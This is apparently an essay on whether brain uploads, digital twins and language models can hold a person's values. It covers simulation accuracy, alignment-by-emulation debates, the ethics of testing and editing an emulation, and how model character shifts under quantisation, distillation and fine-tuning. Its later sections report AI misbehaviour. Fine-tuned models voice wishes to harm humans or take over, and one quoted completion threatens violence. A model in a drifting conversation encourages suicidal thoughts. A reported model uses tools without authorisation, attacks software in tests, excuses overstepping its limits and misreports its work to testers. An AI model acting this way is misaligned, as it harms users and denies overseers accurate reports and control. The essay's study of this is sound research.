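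In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues released a mega-study in which they ran 19 further studies on people from this panel and their digital twins. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only basic demographic facts did equally well on that measure. The twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's, so they poorly predicted who would answer higher or lower than others. The researchers later published their findings under a title that calls digital twins "funhouse mirrors".

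Predictions can have high accuracy and a low correlation because most people are fairly close to average. In Park's study, predicting the average personality score for everyone gave an error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, and simulations given only basic facts had the same error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same problem in models that estimate personality from what someone has written. Many of these models give estimates close to the population average, or to their own default for a typical person, and still have a low average error. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

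A model that gives everyone an ordinary amount of guilt will be roughly right about most people, but badly wrong about a man who feels none or someone who has given a kidney to a stranger. A tester should therefore check separately how well a method copies the consciences of people with unusual morals.

### Moral choices

Most research on whether language models can predict moral judgements is about people in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples. The ETHICS benchmark tests whether a model can predict common reactions to moral situations, and Delphi is a model that answers moral questions in ways many people find intuitive. Critics objected that the people whose judgements were used to build Delphi were too alike. But even with a perfectly representative sample, a model could predict what most people think about lying to a dying friend without being able to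 predict what one particular woman thinks.

Park and colleagues repeated several experiments, including one that tested whether people become more willing to harm someone who has been dehumanised, or portrayed as less than human. Among the human participants, the effect was tiny and could easily have been chance. Simulations given only basic facts about a person showed a clear increase in willingness to harm, while those given only survey answers showed a clear decrease. Those given the interview, with or without the survey answers, showed no reliable effect. It is encouraging that the interview-based simulations matched the people, but this is a group result from a single experiment, so it can't show that any one person's simulation had that person's scruples.

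The economic games are a better test of individuals, because people have to act on their values. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split some money with another, who has no say. In the trust game, one player hands over money, hoping the other will give some of it back. These games measure something like generosity and good faith, though only with small sums at stake.

The simulations were poor at predicting people's choices about sharing and trusting. Those given the surveys and the two-hour interview about people's lives were no more accurate than those given only basic facts, and neither was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. The richer simulations were somewhat worse at picking out the more generous people. Their choices had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 with the real ones, compared with 0.56 for simulations given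 only basic facts. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 across the two weeks, so unpredictable behavior doesn't explain the failure.

The simulations also tended to choose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did. When the researchers trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, it contributed too much instead, and it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. A side-load of a stingy man could therefore be generous because of how its makers trained it, even if every opinion it expressed was recognisably his.

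### Saying and doing

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake. This seems right, because a man asked whether he is generous will describe the person he hopes he is, and his simulation will learn that description. Its answers will match his on a questionnaire, where he is also describing himself, but will differ from what he does when he has to give money away.

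Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews also contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that he probably has no boss. Such inferences are useful, but making them is closer to knowing facts about him than to having his dispositions.

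Even a side-load that predicted people's conduct perfectly might not share their values. A wife may know exactly when her husband will lie about what he spent on the car, but knowing this doesn't make her a liar. A model could predict that a woman would run into the road to save a child without being disposed to protect anyone itself. It would have her values only if it acted on them when its own choices had consequences. This difference would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to make AI systems safe by having them imitate good people.

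Researchers could test an upload with real consequences by repeating Crockett's experiment, which measured how much money people required to give a stranger electric shocks. They could reward the upload with something it needed, such as computing time, and compare how much it required per shock with how much the original had required. Because people differ in this amount, the test could show whether the upload minded hurting people as much as the original did, which a questionnaire about kindness could not.

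The upload's beliefs about its own future would also matter. Brunet conjectures, but has not tested, that a copy that knows it can be restored from a backup will gradually stop behaving like a person whose mistakes are permanent. He thinks the effect would appear only over a long time, and only to judges who knew to look for things like caution and the weight someone gives to past promises. If he is right, the copy's friends might see its conscience weaken even if the copying was perfect. To separate this effect from copying errors, researchers could back up one group of copies but not another, and tell each group the truth about whether it had backups.

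These tests require knowing how the original behaved, and the original can't be questioned after a destructive scan. Someone planning such an upload should therefore take the tests beforehand, with real money and real people wherever possible, and take them twice. If she took them only once, nobody could tell whether a different answer from the upload was a fault in the copy or an answer she might have given herself two weeks later.

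## What uploads would imply about giving AI systems human values

An upload is a program running on a computer, so if a faithful upload would have the values of the person it copies, then a program can have human values. People who agree with Jaeger that only living things can care about anything will deny that an upload would have those values. But anyone who accepts that the upload of a kind woman would be kind can't also say that AI systems must lack human values because they are digital. They would have to point to some other difference between uploads and AI systems, such as how each is made.

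The builders of an upload would copy whatever produces the woman's honesty, even if they had no idea what it was. AI developers, by contrast, start with a network that can do almost nothing and adjust billions of numbers until its answers score well. If they reward honest answers, they might get a system that cares about the truth, but they might also get one that cares about approval, or one that has learned to be honest when people are likely to check. All of these could give the same answers during training. The argument from uploads implies only that a program with human values is possible, not that training would produce one.

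A commenter on the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument about AI in general. He argues that if humans can be nice, a sufficiently human-like AI can be too. He thinks niceness depends on the part of the brain that contains our innate drives. This part is made up of a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness. By his estimate, neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 would take three centuries, so nobody will soon be able to build such an AI by following the brain's design.

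Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't count on a clever enough AI to arrive at good values by itself. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand exactly why people value honesty and use that understanding to persuade them to give up their steel. Uploads would illustrate the thesis too, since faithful copies of a kind engineer and a cruel one might be equally good at engineering.

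The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show that human values would be rare among trained systems. Training on human writing might make those values fairly common. But developers would need evidence of that from the systems themselves, and couldn't infer it from how intelligent the systems were.

### Whether an aligned AI would have to contain a copy

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth treats a fast upload that still looks after its original as proof that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. He thinks it is very difficult in practice to make an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her without basing it, openly or not, on an emulation of her. He also finds it plausible, though less certain, that a perfectly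 aligned successor would have to be an emulation.

An AI could come to contain such an emulation even if nobody scanned the woman's brain. Suppose developers build a system to do what she wants, and it makes each decision using a model of her that it learned by watching her. A crude model would be enough to order her groceries, but to decide whether she would want her mother moved to a nursing home, the system would need to model her guilt, her memories and her views about duty. Wyeth expects that as the decisions became more varied, the model would have to grow into something like a full emulation, though it might never need to include details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses.

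Another participant in the discussion objected that any powerful system that dealt with a person would build an accurate model of her, whether or not it was aligned with her. A con man may understand his victim better than her friends do. The reply was that having a model of someone is different from putting it at the centre of one's decisions. This is true, but it means that something other than the model has to make the system care about her and use the model for her benefit.

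Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against his view. His main reason is that a person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, in which case nobody could work out exactly what she values without more or less running her mind. He adds that people's values usually refer to the people who hold them. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems himself.

He considers several ordinary cases in which people seem to be aligned with others without being copies of them:

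- Altruists care about many other people, but usually less than they care about themselves. A completely selfless one might be roughly aligned with other selfless people, and Wyeth accepts this as a possible counterexample. He suspects, though, that each of them would build a slightly different ideal world.
- Parents care about their children, but he thinks they achieve much of the apparent alignment by shaping the children's values to match their own. They also have detailed mental models of their children.
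- Friends are somewhat aligned with each other, and he thinks that the closeness of a friendship essentially consists in how well each friend can simulate the other. He therefore counts friendship as support for his view.

I find his treatment of parents and friends unconvincing. A mother gets up six times a night for a newborn whose mind she hardly knows, and will probably never know as well as her husband's. A couple going through a bitter divorce can simulate each other in great detail and use this to choose the most hurtful thing to say. Knowing someone's mind makes help more useful, but it doesn't seem to create the wish to help.

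Wyeth could answer that he is talking about near-perfect alignment, which parents don't achieve, since they make their children go to school and eat vegetables. But people who fear being killed by AI might gladly accept a good parent's imperfect concern. A commenter asked him why anyone should aim for a perfectly aligned AI instead of one that cares just enough to keep us alive in comfort. If that would be enough, the examples of altruists and parents matter more than he allows, because they show that one mind can care about another without containing a copy of it.

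The same commenter questioned whether a copy would be enough. People's preferences are often vague or contradictory, and there might be facts about the right way to make them definite. If so, an AI could follow those facts without emulating anybody, while an emulation might never discover them or might not be interested. Wyeth doubts that such facts exist, but says his plan doesn't depend on whether they do. Its purpose is to prevent extinction, and surviving uploads would have plenty of time to work on the philosophy.

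### Predicting a person without sharing her aims

Since nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail, Wyeth proposes creating an emulation by imitation learning, in which developers train a system to predict what a person will do. He hopes that simulating her mind will turn out to be the best way to predict her. The simulation would then behave like her in new situations too, because it would be using the same mind.

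The standard objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the trained system to an alien actress who could learn to predict every word a human says without wanting any of the things humans want. He adds that the actress would have to be cleverer than the person she predicts.

This sounds odd, since a perfect simulation of the woman would need to be only as clever as she is. But a simulation produces one thing she might do, whereas a predictor has to say how likely each possibility is. Suppose that she would choose tea 70 per cent of the time. To estimate this to within about five percentage points, someone would have to run the simulation n times, where

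√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n) = 0.05, so n = 84

If developers wanted to know what the person being simulated would choose after an event that happens in only one run in a thousand, they might have to throw away the other 999, and would need about 84,000 runs in total. They can't avoid the problem by checking whether a single run matches what she did, because she could have written so many different emails that even a perfect simulation would almost never write the same one. They therefore train the system on probabilities, and whatever calculates those probabilities efficiently may be cleverer than she is and may have aims of its own.

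Wyeth accepts this argument, although he thinks it is unclear whether the predictor would develop any long-term aims beyond predicting. In response, he proposes making the person easier to predict. If someone's next action were certain, a single run of a perfect simulation would give the right answer, and a cleverer predictor would have no advantage. He would therefore give the predictor recordings from the person's brain and body. At first it might simply detect a decision she had already made, so he would supply older and older recordings as training went on, until it had to work out the decision itself.

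He would also train the system from scratch instead of starting with a large existing model, so that it probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person if the precautions failed. He warns against relying on side-loads made by giving a language model a very long description of someone, because he doubts they would keep behaving like that person in unfamiliar situations.

This reply is clever, but it works best with fresh recordings, where it is least useful because the system can predict the woman's nearly certain next action without understanding her. With older recordings, the system has to understand her, but she has also had time to be interrupted or change her mind, so it can again only estimate how likely each action is. Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is keeping the system from having to predict the rest of the world. If the woman's next action depends on whether her phone rings,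 for example, the system must learn about the people who might call her. He would need a very carefully controlled environment, and he is not sure how difficult that would be to arrange.

### Uploading people to make AI safe

Some people hope to avoid these problems by uploading humans before anyone builds another kind of superhuman AI. An upload would get its values from a person, so nobody would have to write those values down or hope that training had produced them. Its builders could also run it faster than a brain. Wyeth imagines doing alignment research at 100 times normal speed, so that an upload would do a year's work in under four days.

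Wyeth admits that emulations would probably improve much more slowly with extra computing power than ordinary AI systems do, so he thinks they would have enough time only if governments or companies paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research. A commenter asked what would happen if one company used only human uploads and another built minds that could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth hopes that regulation would stop the second company or that the uploads would find a way to stay ahead.

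*3. Uploading*, a 2023 essay in a series on AI and ethics, objects that people aren't aligned with one another. Stalin had human values in the sense that he wanted things humans want, such as power and admiration, but he wasn't aligned with the people he ruled. If people could rely on one another's goodwill, they wouldn't need locks or police. Most people have a conscience, but the essay argues that a truly aligned agent would have no selfish desires at all, and would be more like an angel than like even a very good parent. It concludes that uploading without aligned AI is more dangerous than AI without uploading, because the uploads would compete to improve themselves and the winner could dominate everyone else.

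The argument from uploads to AI is weaker than it looks because "human values" can mean either the values a human has or a concern for humans in general, and a faithful upload guarantees only the first. Wyeth would not be troubled by this, because he doesn't believe in "human values" in general and wants to align each system with one person. When a commenter described meeting a charming, almost completely amoral chief executive, Wyeth answered that he would upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. He added that if some turned out to be evil, the rest would have to band together and enforce rules, as people do now.

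But people can do this now partly because a violent man can't copy himself. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers if people could copy it and run it on faster hardware. Nine decent uploads might face ten thousand copies of the tenth. They would need strict control over who could make copies before anyone misused the ability. Wyeth is probably right that selfish humans would be less dangerous than an AI with no concern for people at all, but a safety plan should meet a higher standard than that.

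### What a half-finished project would produce

Researchers trying to upload a person would be able to emulate parts of a brain long before they could emulate a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that other developers would use these parts to build more powerful AI. For example, researchers might work out how the cortex learns while still knowing little about what makes people care about one another. An AI company could use the learning method immediately, before anyone knew how to reproduce a conscience. Filling the gaps in a brain model with machine learning might make matters worse, because it is easier to find something that makes the model work than to find what the human brain does.

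The commenter who wrote about innate drives agrees that a project aiming at complete uploads would probably be harmful. But he defends mapping the brain's wiring, because he thinks researchers would learn more from the map about compassion than about the cortex. Smaller studies have already examined the cortex closely, whereas the neurons behind our innate drives are varied and poorly understood. His opponent replies that many researchers have justified risky work by saying it would help safety more than AI development, and that funders have been bad at telling when this was true. Funders should probably be more suspicious of a project that would reveal how people learn than of one that would reveal why they feel compassion.

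AI developers have taken little from neuroscience so far, so the danger may be small. But they may have taken little only because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much that developers could use.

### Whether uploads could arrive in time

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the emulation researcher Max Schons says he first became interested in the field mainly as a way to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models might make the models act more in line with human values. He is now less certain, because AI is developing so fast. He still thinks emulations would be valuable, but mostly for neuroscience and medicine.

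Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades. The largest attempt so far is a long way from one. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed, which would have taken about ten hours. They had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation could not have revealed anything about that researcher's conscience.

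*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, quotes a more exact forecast from Schons. He guesses that a human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The memo predicts artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It also suggests that Schons is describing an average brain that can't learn, rather than a copy of a particular person. Such an emulation wouldn't help someone who wanted an upload for its moral values.

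Advanced AI could speed up the work, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. Researchers would then want to scan and test at least one whole mouse brain before destroying a human one. The memo estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year even if AI did all the thinking. The emulation might therefore come too late to help with the arrival of the AI that made it possible.

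Cost is a further problem. The memo estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. Each subjective hour of thought would therefore cost at least $4,000, and Wyeth's research at 100 times normal speed would not be feasible. These estimates are rough, and the author used an AI model extensively to make them, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before uploads could compete with ordinary AI systems on price.

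More funding might bring uploads sooner. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, and AI companies spend vastly more on AI research than anyone spends on emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a forum discussion, gives uploads only a small chance of coming first, but suggests that the neuroscience might be useful sooner, by improving connections between brains and computers. According to the memo, most of the value of emulation research lies in the narrow case where governments agree to a worldwide pause on advanced AI and keep to it for long enough. Wyeth's plan also depends on a pause, so even the plan's supporters would have reason to work on the pause first.

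### Adjusting the values of a mind that matters

Even if uploads arrive in time, their builders might not fully trust them. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggests editing, monitoring and controlling an uploaded human, since researchers could read and change every part of its brain. The commenter calls the idea dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes what this might involve. In its thought experiment, a company makes an emulation called Emma in 2080. She isn't an upload in the usual sense, because her makers combine scans of thousands of volunteers instead of copying one person. Once she can think clearly, they test her. For instance, they let her believe she has escaped and offer her what look like chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her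 memory, alter her brain and test her again. They also make her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. One stage lasts ten million years for her and just under two years for the company.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company risks wronging Emma in ten ways: creating her for its own purposes, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her work, confining her, limiting her abilities and giving her no say in the rules she lives under. They don't claim that every emulation would suffer all of this, but they argue that several of these wrongs come from safety measures that are hard to do without. For example, if Emma knew when she was being tested, she could behave well until her release, so the company has a reason to lie to her.

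The case against brainwashing is stronger for an upload than for Emma, who starts out with hardly any beliefs or desires. For example, engineers might upload a generous woman who has never forgiven her brother for stealing their mother's savings, and reduce her capacity for resentment before giving her any power. She would wake up and forgive him. She might be happier and safer to be around, but other people would have made one of the most personal decisions of her life for her. Reducing her resentment would be different if the scan had made her more resentful than the original, because the engineers would be repairing damage they had caused.

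The edit would also weaken the reason for trusting her. The case for uploads as safe AI is that a faithful copy of a decent person would be decent. Each time the engineers change her values, she becomes less of a copy and more of a new mind they designed, and they know much less about designing minds than about copying them. They would have to test her again after each change, and a proper test would require deceiving her.

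A volunteer might have agreed to everything before her scan. Emma could not have agreed beforehand, because she did not exist until the process was under way. People sometimes agree to experiments that will mislead them, so a volunteer could also consent to being deceived without knowing the details. But the upload might change her mind after she woke, as Durham's Copy did, and the engineers would have to let her refuse. Bradley and Saad add that consent has to last through any changes to her mind. If she agreed to the second edit only because of the first, her agreement would count for very little.

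They also consider whether the company could make it up to Emma by giving her a life that is good overall, and answer that kindness doesn't cancel a wrong. A man who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't excuse himself by saying he once supported her pay rise. A pleasant life for the final version also wouldn't compensate the earlier versions that the company had deleted. The company might argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. They reply that every company could say the same, and that companies acting on this argument would create the race they feared.

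Doubts about whether an emulation has feelings wouldn't settle the matter either. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has interests of her own at 50 per cent or more, but say that even a 1 per cent chance would require a justification. At 1 per cent, ten million years of testing is equivalent, on average, to 100,000 years of testing someone who certainly matters. People who are sure that only living things can feel will put the probability lower, but it would have to be extremely low to make the total small.

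Bradley and Saad don't think it is impossible to align such a mind ethically, but they want people to delay making minds like Emma's until someone has a plan for both safety and decent treatment. They tentatively suggest legal protections and a tax that would rise with the number of signs that a system has interests and with how badly its owners would be treating it if it had them. An upload would show almost every such sign, so the tax on altering one against her will would be very high. A healthy volunteer would lose little by waiting for these rules, but a dying one might lose her only chance to be uploaded, and she might well say she would prefer being edited to dying.

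## What happens to a language model's character when the model is changed

Developers often change language models and can ask them the same questions before and after each change, whereas nobody can test a person's conscience before and after an upload. Language models are minds only in a loose sense, but they are the only digital minds whose displayed values anyone can measure this way. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate the likely next word in a text. Developers can move these numbers to another machine, store them less precisely or adjust them through further training, and then check whether the model still gives honest and kind answers.

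### Where a model's persona comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Suppose a story says that Linda wants a reference from David, a former colleague who is secretly after the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to work out what a man like David would do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to play a great many characters in this way, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that people talk to. This character is the model's persona.

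Companies deliberately shape a model's persona. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training, in which developers choose examples of how the model should and should not behave and train it on them. The human writing it was trained on still affects how it behaves. One of Anthropic's Claude models, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Probably no one trained it to say that, and Marks and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on the people in its training text.

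A model can draw on fictional machines too. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, presumably because people have written so much about Bostrom's imagined paperclip-making AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training text, and the resulting assistants behaved better.

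If this account is right, the same weights that produce a kind assistant could also produce a cruel one. A change to the model might therefore alter the assistant's character slightly or bring out a different character altogether.

### The same weights on other chips

Moving a model to another chip comes closest to changing only the substrate, since the weights and the arithmetic stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software still produce different outputs on different graphics processors, even when the software always picks the most likely next word.

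The same model can write different text on different chips because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the first 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more figures, but they add a huge number of values, and different chips add them in different orders. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and that word affects everything it writes afterwards.

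*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions they handled at once. It reports, in ten-thousandths, how much the probability of the model's first-choice word varied. A change from "glad" to "happy" would not matter, but if a model is almost equally likely to lie or to refuse to lie, rounding could decide which it does. The honest shopper and her exact copy would sometimes act differently for a similar reason.

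The 2026 work also offers a fix, which is to make every chip add the numbers in the same order. With this software, the model's main calculations came out identical to the last digit on three families of Nvidia chips. So the only differences the hardware had introduced in those calculations were rounding errors. A functionalist would expect this, but all three families do the same kind of arithmetic, and it is much less certain that a chip can do everything a neuron does.

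### Weights stored with fewer digits

Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely. Sixteen binary digits, or bits, can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent 16 and two bits can represent four. A quantised model is a little like a brain emulation whose builders saved money by recording the strength of each synapse less precisely.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, gave six models the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, which has 60 statements and sorts people into 16 types. At full precision, four models scored as ENFJ, a warm and encouraging type. The other two scored as ENTJ, which differs in putting logic ahead of feelings and of how decisions affect people. The researchers then reduced the weights to four bits in two ways, and nine of the 12 resulting versions kept their original type.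 At two bits, four of the six models kept theirs. Every version that changed type switched between putting logic first and putting feelings first.

A personality type is a crude measure. One letter changes when a total crosses the midpoint, so a tiny shift can change the type while a larger one leaves it the same. A questionnaire about warmth also doesn't show whether a model will lie. Still, all six models had the same type at two-bit precision. With only six models this may be chance, but something similar could happen to low-detail uploads. Such a copy might be no worse a person than the original, but if it were more like everybody else, her family would still have lost the person they knew.

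### Learning a preference from random numbers

Companies often train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student then often named the teacher's animal as its favourite, although the animal appeared nowhere in the lists.

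They found a stronger effect with politicians. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while one trained on lists from a teacher biased towards Trump named him in about 78 per cent. Filtering the data more carefully would probably not have helped, because a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 means guessing. Cloud's team had also passed on misaligned behaviour, which matters much more than a preference for owls.

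But the effect is uneven. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested hardly changed, and some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. With its usual instructions, one student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. Without those instructions, the figure was 13 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent it had started with.

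Cloud's team thought that teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning that both had to start from the same weights. They had a mathematical argument for this. If two models start out the same, a small step towards imitating one of the teacher's habits also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree. They trained thousands of students from small models and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student of an unbiased teacher:

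| How teacher and student were related | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Even between models of different designs, 774 students passed this test, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229 passes. A shared starting point therefore seems to help a great deal, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Unlike Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also saw the effect after training a whole model, though their models were tiny by current standards and had not been trained as assistants.

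A person and a language model don't share starting weights, so a side-load trained on someone's diary is unlikely to absorb the parts of her conscience that she never wrote about. But if a company used that side-load to train a cheaper one from the same base model, the second might inherit faults from the first that nobody could find in the training data.

### Training on one bad habit

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When asked about unrelated things, the model then said it wanted to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

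In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 other models. They trained one version of each model on thousands of examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

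GPT-4o changed much as Betley's team had reported, and its score for deception rose by 23 percentage points. But only two of the 12 other models, both very large, became more misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs. The best-known figure from the original study, 20 per cent of answers misaligned, came from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, 6 per cent of answers were misaligned.

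Marks and colleagues explain the change by asking what sort of person would slip security holes into a stranger's code. That person is probably unkind, so training on such code makes the model more likely to play someone unkind. This fits the finding that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming nasty in general if the request in each training example openly asks for it. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising real bullying teaches bullying. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that remedies like this can leave the bad behaviour in place, where another prompt can bring it out.

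Researchers have also tried to repair the damage. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on several moral dimensions, such as care and authority. The average score was −0.319 before the bad training, 0.004 after it and −0.238 after corrective training, so the correction undid about three quarters of the change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models worse and then better again.

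Good early training did not protect models from the effects of this kind of narrow training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all four of its models became misaligned afterwards, including the one trained on the most text about well-behaved AI. Stopping the narrow training early worked better. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the affected models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task before their other answers got worse.

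Anyone who plans to edit uploads has reason to worry about unintended changes in character. An employer might train an upload to cut corners at work and find that she had also begun lying to her children. The GPT-4o result alone is not enough reason to expect this, since she would not have villainous characters to draw on in the same way. But the employer would still have to check her behaviour at home as well as at work.

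### Conversations that change the persona

A model can also start behaving out of character without any change to its weights. In 2025 a team led by Runjin Chen found a way to measure this using what they called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, researchers record the activity inside a model when it displays a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. They average each set of recordings, then subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. Adding the result to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

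Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did something similar with whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and found that the main difference among the roles was how closely each resembled the usual assistant. They then had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model gradually moved so far from its usual character that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

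Moving away from the assistant does not always make a model harmful. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon was more willing to help with crimes. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers to the next question. Lu and colleagues also tested software that pushes a model's activity back whenever it moves too far from the assistant. In two models, prompts designed to trick them then produced nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful answers, and scores did not fall on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

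I doubt that this should count as value drift. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. The change was more like a person acting differently around old friends than a lasting change in character, and the usual assistant returns in a new conversation. An upload, however, would remember the conversation and might still be affected by it the next day.

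### Good moral talk and unauthorised actions

Language models have become fluent in human morality by learning from human writing, but they don't judge quite as people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short stories about moral wrongs that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger models differed more from the Americans' judgements than its smaller models did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that advanced models also fail to reflect the variety of values among people.

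In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model used outside tools and services without asking and was dishonest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

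The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain describes how hard it is to make a model push through obstacles and still respect limits. The two aims conflict because a model that has learned never to give up may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. But this conflict doesn't explain why the model misreported what it had done.

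The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model carried out an unauthorised attack by tampering with software that its targets relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside its limits but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

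Most people who have broken a rule will recognise those excuses. Human writing contains many of them, as well as lies told to employers and stories about people who got away with it, so a model can be very human and still untrustworthy. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to reward the right behaviour in later versions built on the same base model, though this training may only teach a model to recognise when people are likely to check.

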